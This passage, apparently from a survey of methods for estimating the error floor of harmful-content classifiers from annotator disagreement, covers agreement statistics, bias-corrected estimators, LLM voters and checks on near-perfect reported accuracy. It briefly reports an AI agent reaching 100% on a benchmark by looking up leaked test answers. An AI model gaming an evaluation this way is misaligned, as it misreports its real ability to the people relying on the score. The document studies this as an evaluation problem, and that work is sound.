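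For each scenario, the annotators had definitions of five critical details to look for. They mainly checked what an answer disclosed, and Zhu and colleagues say the levels don't establish whether the information is correct or would work in practice. Two people could agree that an answer contains a complete procedure and still disagree about how much it would help someone cause harm.

Zhu and colleagues also built an automated grader, which reached an F1 of 0.88 at detecting partial details or more. The two human labellers rarely disagreed and settled their differences when they did, so most of the grader's errors are probably its own mistakes rather than a result of disagreement over the labels.

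*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.96 between experts' ratings of 360 questions across 12 disciplines and the combined ratings of three language models. This figure doesn't measure agreement among the experts. Both the experts and the models rated the danger of each question without looking at any answer. They looked up how strictly regulations control the substance or technique and judged whether the request was defensive, informational, dual-use or openly about weapons. A fixed table then turned those two ratings into a severity level. Li and colleagues describe this as applying rules rather than making a subjective judgment.

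A smaller part of the same study is much more informative about the harm in answers. Three doctoral candidates from the relevant field independently rated each of 173 responses to dangerous scientific questions. They checked the science and drafted a plan based on the response to find out what was missing. On average, this took almost an hour and a half per response. They then rated three things:

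| What the experts rated | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Executability: how complete and feasible the procedure is | Four defined levels | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk: how much the response adds to what is publicly available | Four defined levels | 0.768 |
| Overall harmfulness | Five levels, from "negligible" to "extremely high" | 0.568 |

The same experts rated the same responses throughout, so differences in how clear the harm was can't explain the lower figure for overall harmfulness. Li and colleagues suggest the experts weighed the parts differently. One expert might worry most about a detailed procedure that could do limited damage, and another about a vague description of something catastrophic.

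This is good evidence that agreement depends heavily on the question, but it doesn't show which feature of the question matters most, because the first two scales were both narrower and defined in more detail than the third. Each response went through two rounds of review, and if the experts changed their ratings as a result, all three figures overstate how well independent experts would agree.

Li and colleagues also combined the ratings into one score, for which alpha was 0.832. The designers of the formula gave executability and net-new risk equal weight, though the experts seem to have differed on how to weigh the two. The formula also multiplies the result by the question's severity, which is the same for all three experts and so probably raises their agreement by itself.

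The experts in *CyberDualEval* had a detailed rubric with definitions, worked examples and rules for breaking ties, but they chose the same level only about half the time. They had to predict how much work remained after a demonstration they hadn't seen, while the annotators in *BioDisclose* could look for specific details in a finished answer. Rubrics may help most when the text contains the information labellers need.

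Labellers can also agree on a wrong judgment of how dangerous a response is. Li and colleagues altered critical values, such as temperatures and concentrations, in harmful responses so that the procedures would no longer work. When a language model gave each response one overall harm score, the scores barely changed. Their own method, which checks a response against a list of necessary steps and conditions, gave scores 27% lower. A panel of models giving overall scores could have agreed perfectly before and after the change and still failed to detect that the procedures had stopped working.

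### Why the figures can't be ranked

The results are somewhat easier to compare when converted into how often two labellers disagree. The last column applies the bracket to the yes-or-no questions, assuming a similar labeller supplies each reference label.

| Study | Labellers per item | Question | Two labellers disagree | Implied Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | 5 crowd workers | Severity of bullying, four levels | 60–62% | – |
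| Muhumuza and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | Hateful, offensive or normal | At least 32% | – |
| Foo and Khoo | 3 crowd workers | Safe or unsafe | 31% | 19.5–31.4% |
| *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* | 5 models | Safe or unsafe | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| Saebo and colleagues | 3 security experts | Ease of attack, four levels | 47.5% | – |
| Saebo and colleagues | 3 security experts | Safe or risky, same ratings | 17.6% | 9.8–17.6% |
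| Young and Moody | 5 models | Code or knowledge | 6% | 3.2–6.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 annotators | Level of disclosure, four levels | At most about 5% | – |

Disagreement rates depend on how many levels the labelling scale has. In the table's two rows for *CyberDualEval*, merging four levels into two cuts disagreement from 47.5% to 17.6% without changing anyone's opinion. On the four-level scale, the security experts disagreed almost as often as the crowd workers who judged bullying, so the apparent fall in disagreement as harms become more technical may partly reflect the scales used.

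Chance-corrected figures would not solve the problem, because they depend on how common each label is. In Young and Moody's study, kappa was 0.876 overall but ranged from about 0 to 1 across the four sources. It was near 0 for the 473 prompts from RMCBench, a set of requests for malicious code. The majority label was "code" for every one of these prompts, so there was almost no variation for the models to agree on. For another source, MalwareBench, all five models labelled every prompt "code", and the paper gives a kappa of 1.

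The choice of items can have a similar effect. Bisharat and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.32 over all their comments. For the 9,553 selected comments, alpha was 0.19 on the three levels of bullying and 0.09 with "not cyberbullying" included as a fourth level. The workers and their votes were the same in each case. The full set contains many comments that most workers found harmless, and removing them leaves comments that are harder to tell apart. Reporting only the 0.32 would make judgments of bullying look over three times as consistent as reporting only the 0.09.

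The labellers differ too. None of these studies had crowd workers and specialists judge the same misuse outputs, so the table can't show how much of the apparent decline comes from the harms and how much from the labellers. Models used as labellers may also have learned similar habits from similar training data, which would make them agree more often than independent labellers would.

A developer of a cyber-misuse classifier therefore shouldn't take 9.8–17.6% as the limit for their own product. Saebo and colleagues rated known vulnerabilities, many chosen because working exploits already existed. Real traffic contains far more ordinary programming questions, which experts would rarely dispute, so the overall disagreement rate would be lower. Experts could still disagree just as often about borderline requests.

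## Estimating the Bayes error from annotations

A developer who wants a limit for their classifier has to estimate it from labels on their own items. The range calculated from the disagreement rate is often too wide to help, since its upper end can be almost twice its lower end. Several votes on each item can narrow the range, but only if there are enough votes and they come from the same labeling process as the reference labels.

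### Averaging the minority share

Ishida and colleagues find the share of labellers who gave the less popular answer to each item, and average those shares over all items:

estimated Err* = average of min(η̂, 1 − η̂)

Here η̂ is the share of labellers who called the output harmful. If three of ten labellers call one output harmful and all ten call another harmless, the outputs contribute 0.3 and 0, and the estimate is their average, 15%. This is a plug-in estimate because it treats the observed vote shares as the true soft labels.

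The method needs neither a classifier nor the texts. Ishida and colleagues give the example of a hospital that keeps records of its doctors' decisions and how confident they were, but not the patients' data. A developer could similarly publish vote counts for outputs about weapons without publishing the outputs.

If the shares were exact soft labels, the estimate would be right on average. With 1,000 randomly chosen items, it would fall within 2.1 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

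An alternative is to train a classifier and put its probabilities into the formula. When Ishida and colleagues tried this on simulated data with yes-or-no training labels, the estimate tended to be too low in three of four set-ups. Neural networks are often overconfident, so their probabilities lie too close to 0 and 1.

### Too few votes per item

Most datasets have only a few votes per item, which makes the plug-in estimate too low. With one vote there is no minority, so the estimate is always zero. With three votes, the labellers split with probability 3η(1 − η) and the minority share is then one third, so an item contributes η(1 − η) on average. For an item with η = 0.5, that is 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5.

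| Votes per item | Soft label 0.5 | Soft label 0.3 | Soft label 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.254 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 0.444 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The estimate is too low because a small sample from an evenly divided pool of annotators usually leans one way by chance, and the formula counts that lean as real agreement. In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, where annotators are evenly split on 50, three votes per output would give an expected estimate of 1.25%, while the true Bayes error is 2.5%. The upper bound on F1 would then appear to be 0.92 instead of 0.857.

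With three independent votes, the expected plug-in estimate is exactly half the pairwise disagreement rate. This is below the lower end of the Cover–Hart bracket whenever labellers disagree at all. For the Singlish comments that Foo and Khoo collected, the plug-in estimate is 15.7%, while the lower end of the bracket is 19.5%.

Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the whole pool's majority answer to each item is known. Each item then contributes the share of its votes that went against that answer, even if that share is more than half. But the bias is largest on the most contested items, where a handful of votes isn't enough to tell which answer has the majority.

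Ushio and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate is never too high on average, and that with m votes per item its expected shortfall is at most:

E[min(η(1 − η) / (m·|2η − 1|), √(π / 2m))]

The first term is smaller for items with soft labels well away from 0.5 and shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The second term is smaller for items near 0.5 and shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Raising m from 5 votes to 20 therefore cuts the bound to a quarter on clear items but only halves it on evenly split ones.

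A developer doesn't know the soft labels, so Ushio and colleagues also derive a version of their bound that needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best available classifier. For 10,000 images with about 50 votes each and a classifier error of 0.05%, this version limits the bias to 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues.

That improvement depends on nearly all the items being clear. For a set with five votes per item and a best classifier that is wrong 15% of the time, the new formula allows a bias of up to 0.38, which is no help because the Bayes error can't be more than 0.15.

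Statistical corrections can recover some of the shortfall. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested three estimators on simulated labels with seven categories and a true Bayes error of 0.261:

| Estimator | Average bias, 3 votes | Average bias, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.072 | −0.044 |
| Mixture empirical Bayes | +0.001 | +0.003 |
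| NSB | +0.064 | +0.040 |

The mixture method estimates how votes usually split across the whole dataset and uses this to adjust each item's vote shares. NSB is an older estimator whose estimates are too high here. The 95% confidence interval around the plug-in estimate missed the true value in all 100 simulated datasets because it accounts for the number of items but not for the bias from having few votes per item. The range from plug-in to NSB contained the true value every time. The mixture method's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks because the simulated data came from the family of distributions that the method assumes.

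The choice of estimator also changes the result on real data. GoEmotions is a collection of texts labelled for 27 emotions plus "neutral", with about three annotators per text. For its yes-or-no labels, Inoshita estimated the Bayes error at 0.027 with the plug-in method, 0.037 with a bias correction and 0.112 with NSB.

### Votes from a different label process

Collecting more votes reduces the bias from small samples, but it can't fix votes that answer a different question from the reference labels.

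Ishida and colleagues ran into this problem with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into two groups, such as animals and artefacts, and estimated the Bayes error from CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each test image. For all four groupings they tried, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a test error below the estimate, which should not have happened if the estimate was right for those test labels.

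They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set. Its error rose slightly when they replaced test images that duplicated training images, and much more on a set of new images, but it stayed below the estimate of the Bayes error.

The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The builders of CIFAR-10 searched for images by class name, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, and had people filter out mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. Their votes therefore reflect how hard it is to recognise a degraded image, while the original labels came from search terms matched to the full-size pictures.

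When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the network against labels drawn at random from the votes, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated limit. Even a classifier that always predicts the original label would disagree with the drawn label 20% of the time on an image that only 80% of voters classify correctly.

The mismatch also casts doubt on the bias bound of 0.00276, which is for the same images and votes. The calculation assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the network's error on the original labels, but the Bayes error for the CIFAR-10H votes is apparently higher.

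A misuse evaluation could easily go wrong in the same way. For example, crowd workers who see only the text might disagree about many vulnerability-scan requests, while the reference labels come from experts who know who sent each one. A limit estimated from the crowd's votes would then be too high for a classifier that sees the account history, and an error rate below it would not be suspicious. As with the bracket, votes from a like-minded panel would instead give a limit too low for a more varied group's labels.

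### Repairing the votes with reference labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a repair for votes from the wrong process. It requires one label per item from the right process, which a test set already has if each reference label comes from one labeller. The steps are:

1. Sort the items by vote share.
2. Replace the shares with the values that come closest to the reference labels, measured by squared error, without ever decreasing along the sorted list. This is isotonic regression.
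3. Average min(value, 1 − value) over the items, as before.

Suppose crowd workers vote on 400 outputs and experts supply the reference labels. The counts are invented.

| Crowd votes for "harmful" | Outputs | Labelled harmful by experts | Repaired soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 100 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

The experts called slightly fewer outputs harmful in the second group than in the first, so the regression merges the two groups and assigns both a value of 3%. The estimated Bayes error is 30% from the crowd's votes alone and 4.5% after the correction.

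The repair assumes that ranking items by their vote shares gives the same order as ranking them by the true soft labels of the reference process. The crowd can be far too hesitant or too strict, as long as outputs that the experts are more likely to call harmful also get a larger share of the crowd's votes for harmful. Under this assumption, the estimate slowly approaches the true value as the number of items grows. The main term in the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items. Random noise in the vote shares adds another term that more items don't remove.

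The assumption could fail badly for misuse. Crowd workers might find a lurid crime story more alarming than a dry chemical procedure, while experts consider the story harmless and the procedure dangerous. If a set contained equal numbers of each, the regression would assign 0.5 to every item and estimate a Bayes error of 50%, even though the experts agreed with one another on every item.

The values in that example are perfectly calibrated, since half of the items with a value of 0.5 are harmful. Calibration alone therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Ushio and colleagues show the same with two equally common classes that a classifier could separate perfectly. If every item has a value of 0.5, the values are again perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% and the true Bayes error is zero.

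The average of min(value, 1 − value) over calibrated values is the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve if it sees only those values. A classifier that reads the text can do at least as well if the votes depend only on that text. With enough items, a wrong order can therefore make the repaired estimate too high but not too low.

The same caution applies to an estimate for peer review. Ishida and colleagues calibrated reviewers' average scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, against the final decisions to accept or reject. Their estimates of the Bayes error for 2017–2023 ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%. These limits apply only to predicting the decision from the average score, so someone who read the reviews might do better.

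To compare calibration methods on real data, Ushio and colleagues added known amounts of random label noise to six datasets and checked whether the estimates rose as they should. Isotonic regression ranked in the top three of ten methods on five of the datasets. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, did so on all six, although it has no comparable guarantee. The choice of method matters, since beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, had a penalty 37 times that of isotonic regression on one dataset. Ushio and colleagues have since extended the isotonic method to estimate the best achievable AUC and balanced error rate.

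### A limit with stated conditions

Inoshita's framework corrects for few votes and guards against several other mistakes. It defines each limit for a specific annotator population, guideline, context and set of labels. For example, the plug-in estimate for GoEmotions is 0.227 when the emotions are grouped into four classes and 0.258 with seven.

The limit also depends on how the evaluation scores a classifier. Inoshita distinguishes three protocols, which give different results even for a single item with a soft label of 0.7:

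| The classifier is scored against | Best possible result |
|---|---|
| One randomly drawn annotator | 30% error |
| The majority vote (here of five annotators) | 16.3% error |
| The full distribution of labels, by cross-entropy | 0.88 bits |

If 70% of annotators would label an item harmful, the classifier's average cross-entropy against their labels is lowest when it gives the item a probability of 0.7. Comparing a classifier's error on majority-vote labels with the lowest possible error on single-annotator labels would make the classifier look better than it is.

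Using the same votes to estimate the limit and to score classifiers would be circular. Suppose five people label an item on which annotators in general are evenly split, and a predictor copies their majority. It disagrees with about 31% of those five votes on average, but it would disagree with 50% of new ones. Inoshita therefore divides the annotators of each item into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring. With three annotators, this leaves only two for the estimate, which worsens the shortage of votes.

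The next step is to try to separate slips from real ambiguity. In Inoshita's model, each annotator usually answers according to the item's underlying distribution but sometimes answers at random. The model can estimate how often this happens because each annotator labels many items and each item has several annotators. Disagreement deconvolution, a way of rescoring classifiers, uses a similar idea.

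With so few votes, noise removal can also remove real disagreement. In a simulation resembling GoEmotions, the true noise rate was 0.212, but the model estimated 0.375. The plug-in estimate after noise removal is therefore too low, and Inoshita uses it only as a conservative floor. Noise removal isn't a reliable correction for the other estimators either, since on GoEmotions it raised the estimates from both the mixture method and NSB.

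Finally, a claim about how much of a classifier's error is irreducible must pass a "claim gate" to be reported. It must hold at the cautious end of both the range of estimators and the 95% confidence interval, for both ways of grouping the emotions.

On GoEmotions, estimates of the irreducible share of one representative classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. The lowest estimate means better models could still remove most of the errors, while the highest means the classifier did better than the limit allows, which Inoshita treats as a sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched protocols. The only claim that passed the gate was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

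### What the figures for offensive tweets support

Detecting offensive tweets is the task in Inoshita's study that is closest to misuse classification. The dataset, now known as MD-Agreement, comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021). It contains 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive.

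| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Estimated Bayes error, before noise removal | 0.173–0.212 |
| Conservative floor, after noise removal | 0.137 |
| Error of a public classifier | 0.332 |

The published votes can be used to check the first figure. The workers split four to one on 29% of the tweets and three to two on about 28%, so the minority shares of 0.2 and 0.4 average about 0.17 over the whole set. Pairs of workers disagreed about 29% of the time, so the Cover–Hart bounds are 17.5% and 29%. The true limit for matching one worker could therefore be above 0.212.

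If the error floor of 0.137 is right, a classifier whose only input is the tweet can be expected to match a randomly chosen worker on at most about 86% of these tweets. At least 41% of the public classifier's error would then be irreducible (0.137 / 0.332).

The gap between 0.137 and 0.332 is much weaker evidence of how far classifiers could improve. This classifier was not trained on the MD-Agreement tweets, so a model trained on them would probably make fewer errors. The published vote splits imply that about 34% of individual votes were "offensive", so a program that never flagged anything would have almost the same error rate as the classifier.

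The floor depends on how much of the disagreement was noise. Inoshita estimates an average noise rate of 15% among these workers and concludes that much of the disagreement over offensiveness and irony is annotation noise. Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets that split workers three to two and found rhetorical questions, anger at nobody in particular, and pronouns that referred to earlier tweets. They concluded instead that the workers had mostly interpreted the tweets differently.

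They had also already removed much of the careless work. They included one test tweet, on which three expert linguists had agreed, in each batch of five, and discarded the batch if the worker got that tweet wrong. They also dropped workers who got less than 70% of the test tweets right. Some slips surely remained, but a worker with consistently unusual views could also look noisy in Inoshita's model. The raw range may therefore be closer to the truth than the floor is.

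None of these figures applies to ordinary traffic, because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately over-sampled ambiguous tweets. They first ran five classifiers on the tweets they had collected. All five agreed on about 92% of the tweets, while they split four to one on 5% and three to two on 3%. Leonardelli and colleagues then took equal numbers from the three groups for people to label. A random sample would probably have produced less disagreement and a lower limit on error.

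### Language models as cheap voters

Because the plug-in estimate needs many votes, a developer might ask a language model to label each item ten times. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much repeated labeling adds. They had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per item.

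If two ratings of the same item have a correlation of ρ, then N ratings carry as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Adding more ratings hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the least correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

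These correlations come from a task of checking answers and may differ when models judge harm. But if a model nearly always gives the same output the same label, ten draws measure that model's consistency, and the minority share will be close to zero even on outputs people would disagree about.

Zhang and Martinez found that mistaking consistency for accuracy can also badly distort estimates of a judge's errors. A standard statistical model that treats repeated ratings as independent underestimated the sum of the judges' false acceptance and false rejection rates in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31.

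Using several different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

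Adding a new model family still seems to help more than adding a new prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

Even independent models could not replace a pool of human annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites earlier findings that models disagree less than people do about safety, so an uncorrected estimate of the Bayes error from model votes would probably be too low for human labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tests a more direct approach, asking models to predict the distribution of human labels. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), earlier research found that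 models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

Model votes may be more useful as input to the isotonic repair, which only needs them to put outputs in the right order. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence, finding that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide people. But to get the order right, the votes must also distinguish an output that 30% of people would call harmful from one that 70% would, and models could be equally divided on both.

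The voters also have to be different from the classifier under test. If a guard model's own scores set the order, the repaired estimate is the error rate that guard would have on the test set at its best threshold. Even a weak guard would then seem to have reached the limit if its threshold was well chosen.

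## Checking a report of near-perfect detection

### A claim of 98% accuracy

Suppose a developer reports that a misuse classifier reached 98% accuracy on 2,000 outputs. Each output got its reference label from one labeller drawn at random from a pool, and two labellers from that pool disagree on 6% of outputs. The Cover–Hart bracket puts the Bayes error between 3.1% and 6%. Even the best possible classifier would therefore make at least about 62 errors on average, but the reported accuracy implies only 40.

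The number of errors varies by chance from one test to the next. A classifier at the limit, with a true error rate of 3.1%, would average 62 errors on 2,000 outputs, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. Forty errors is 2.8 standard deviations below that average, and such a classifier would make 40 or fewer in roughly one test in 500.

The check favors the developer because it uses the lowest Bayes error in the bracket. At the highest, 6%, the best classifier would make 120 errors on average, and 40 errors would be 7.5 standard errors below that average.

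However, the 6% is also an estimate. If the developer measured it on a separate random sample of 2,000 outputs with two labels each, allowing for its uncertainty reduces the gap from 2.8 standard errors to 2.3. If that sample had only 200 outputs, the gap is 1.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence. A smaller test would also weaken the evidence, since an accuracy of 98% on 500 outputs would be only 1.4 standard errors better than the limit.

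If a report fails the check, its accuracy, disagreement rate and description of the labels are probably inconsistent with one another. The developer hasn't necessarily cheated, since several of the possible explanations are innocent. Passing is weak reassurance, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% could have any of the same problems and still pass with a reported accuracy of 96%.

### What could explain the gap

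The developer may have dropped contested outputs before scoring. Suppose labellers are evenly split on 12% of outputs, three people label each output, and the developer keeps only those on which all three agree. Three labellers agree by chance on a quarter of the contested outputs, so the filter removes the other three quarters. The labels on those that remain are as unpredictable as before. The Bayes error falls from 6% to 1.6%, which makes an error rate of 2% possible. A reader can check for this by comparing the number of outputs labelled with the number scored, and by asking for the disagreement rate before and after filtering.

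The reference label may also have come from a majority vote, contrary to the description. With three voters, that could lower the Bayes error to as little as 0.3%. A developer who has kept the individual votes can find out whether this happened by rescoring the same predictions against one randomly chosen vote per output.

Labels from a language model can be even easier to predict, especially if the same model or a closely related one also labelled the classifier's training data. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen's developers labelled training examples by a vote among several Qwen models, which matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9. This is a sensible way to label a large training set, but a classifier could score close to 100% on a test set labelled the same way by reproducing the Qwen models' judgements, including those that people would reject. To check for this,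 evaluators should have people from the intended pool relabel a random sample of the test set without seeing the original labels or the classifier's outputs.

The reference labels may also have come from a different group of people than the one whose disagreement produced the 6%. Such a mismatch probably explains why a network appeared to beat the limit on CIFAR-10. The remedy is to collect new labels from the group whose disagreement the developer measured and score the classifier against those.

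A classifier can also score too well because its training data included the test items or close variants of them. Searching for exact copies would miss many variants. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore groups everything derived from one prompt, including its translations, its disguised versions and a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and puts the whole group into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a model could do well by recognising a topic from its training data.

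Training and test data that come from the same source create a milder form of the same problem. *GLiGuard* describes a model trained on WildGuardTrain and evaluated on five prompt test sets, including WildGuardTest. Even if no item appears in both WildGuard sets, the model may have learned how WildGuard labels borderline prompts, which would help it on WildGuardTest but not on a product with a different policy.

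Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how access to test labels affects a score in *ProbabilityBench*. They wrote programs that simulate cases, such as companies that may default on their debts, and describe each case in a short memo. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, but because the cases are simulated, the exact probability of each outcome is known. So is the Bayes error, which ranged from 1.9% to 16.7% across their tasks. They then had an AI agent write a program to predict the outcomes.

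When the agent also had a file with the test answers, its programs could reach 100% accuracy, often by looking up the answers or memorising corrections. But average accuracy was below the best achievable when Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities. The researchers had told the agent to do as well as possible on that test set, so the experiment shows the effect of leaked labels but doesn't measure how often agents exploit them unprompted.

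Nobody knows the true probabilities for real outputs, but a second round of labels on the same items can serve a similar purpose. Suppose a classifier scores 100% by memorising the reference labels for all 2,000 outputs. It would match a second labeller only as often as the first labeller does, on about 94% of outputs. A classifier that had learned the majority view of each output would, on average, match the new labels at least as often.

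Testing against new labels would also help show whether the result was luck. Dai and colleagues note that measured accuracy can exceed the optimum by chance. A classifier that had exactly reached the limit would beat it in about half of all tests. With a Bayes error of 3.4% and 500 test cases, as in one of their tasks, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 2.8 standard errors, unless the developer tried many versions and reported the best one. With 20 independent tries at the limit, the chance of at least one result as good as 40 errors is about 4%. Versions of the same classifier share many of their errors, so the real chance would be lower.

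Finally, the estimate of the limit could be wrong. Dai and colleagues tested methods that estimate the Bayes error by comparing each case with the most similar other cases. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated ranges were often entirely above the true value because the most similar cases weren't similar enough. A correctly evaluated classifier could then appear to beat the limit. Estimating the limit from disagreement between two labellers on the same output avoids this problem because it doesn't require similar outputs.

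### Labels that follow from how a test set was built

Test sets can contain clues to the label that have nothing to do with danger. These artefacts can help a classifier a great deal when the label comes from how somebody built the test set. For example, if all the harmful prompts came from one website and all the harmless ones from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the website. Artefacts can't help it predict how a random labeller will judge an output that labellers disagree about, because the soft label already reflects everything in the output.

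Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, looked for such clues in six test sets for models that read both images and text. Each test set labels situations as safe or unsafe. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph a train is safe from above a rail yard and unsafe on the track. In the chat part of one set, MSSBench, the safe pictures came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones, which tended to be larger, came from a web search. A rule that labeled every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right on 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

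The models don't seem to have used this shortcut. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size, the AUC of the two open models that ranked the cases best fell by at most 0.013. Barrios and Barrios also released a smaller set of 88 size-matched pairs, on which the rule scored 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92%. But before these checks, a score of 82% on the original set was not evidence that a model could recognise danger.

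They also found other kinds of clue. In MOSSBench, an item's group determines its label, since all 300 items in one group are safe and all 244 in the other are unsafe. On HoliSafe, one model reached an AUC of 0.914 when it was given only the written request. Detecting a danger named in the request is a fair part of the task, but a high score on such requests doesn't show that a model understands the image.

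Clues in training data can mislead a classifier in the same way. An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. This mistake would have raised the classifier's score on a test set built the same way.

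The developers responded by also translating harmless prompts, which solved only part of the problem. On their multilingual test, the smaller released model still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. These false positives are not reflected in its average F1 of 90.9, which comes from seven English-language test sets.

A developer of a text classifier can look for artefacts in the test set by training a simple model on features such as length, language, formatting and source. If that model predicts the labels well, the developer needs to fix the test set before anyone can interpret a high score.

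### Scoring against each labeller

Some near-perfect scores are correct but answer a narrower question than readers assume. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, wanted to know why classifiers for toxic comments scored so well in tests and were received so poorly in practice. They argued that a majority label hides everyone who voted the other way. Their method estimates how often a classifier agrees with individual people, after removing the votes that people cast by mistake or on a whim:

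1. Estimate how often labellers depart from their own usual answer, using comments that the same person labelled twice. If someone departs from it with probability p, two of their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In one group of contested comments, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so p was 17.6%.
2. Remove this noise from the votes. A vote share s becomes (s − p) / (1 − 2p), so a comment that 60% of labellers called toxic becomes one that about 65% would usually call toxic.
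3. Draw at least ten labels for each comment from these adjusted shares.
4. Score the classifier against all the drawn labels.

They applied this to Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 labellers each. They scored an ordinary classifier and an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label.

| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
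| Oracle, adjusted labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real classifier, adjusted labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The best-known result, that the AUC for toxicity falls from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels, while the oracle scored 0.73 against adjusted labels.

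Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's scores the highest that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy, but not of AUC or recall. A classifier can reach a recall of 1 by flagging everything. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it can't rank a comment that 45% of people find toxic above one that nobody finds toxic. In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, the best possible AUC was 0.9955, but an oracle that didn't flag the 50 evenly split outputs would have an AUC of only 0.833 on the same labels. An AUC of 0.73 is therefore not a ceiling for a toxicity classifier that gives graded scores.

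The adjustment for noise raises the oracle's score. Its AUC against the raw individual votes is 0.697, so most of the drop from 1.00 comes from replacing one majority label with many individual ones. The size of the adjustment is uncertain. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate p from how well a statistical model can predict each person's votes, and this method gives the oracle an AUC of 0.806 on Jigsaw.

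The method could be checked on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times. It moved the oracle's accuracy about 27% closer to the value based on people's most frequent answers, and its AUC about 36% closer. So it seems to remove some of the noise but leave most of it in place.

Gordon and colleagues also object to dropping contested items, because users will still disagree about such content when the classifier is in use. A developer who reports 98% against majority labels could also report the share of individual labellers who agree with the classifier's decisions. If the two figures are far apart, many users will think the classifier is wrong even when it matches the majority.

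### Reviewing only the failures

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent failures. They attributed 51.5% to bad labels and 45.6% to real errors by the classifier, and judged the other 2.9% controversial. They blamed the label for 77% of the harmful prompts that the classifier had apparently missed, but for only 3% of the harmless prompts that it had flagged. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

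The developers describe the corrected scores as a "conservative lower bound", because unresolved or unreviewed failures still count against the classifier. In one of the two test rounds, they had reviewed 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses. But reviewing only the failures favours the classifier, because prompts that it and the label both get wrong still count as successes.

Suppose a policy gives a definite answer for each of 1,000 prompts. The labels are wrong on 50 of them and the classifier on 100. The table compares two cases. In the first, the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors. In the second, the classifier repeats half of the label errors, which might happen if its training data had similar flaws.

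| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
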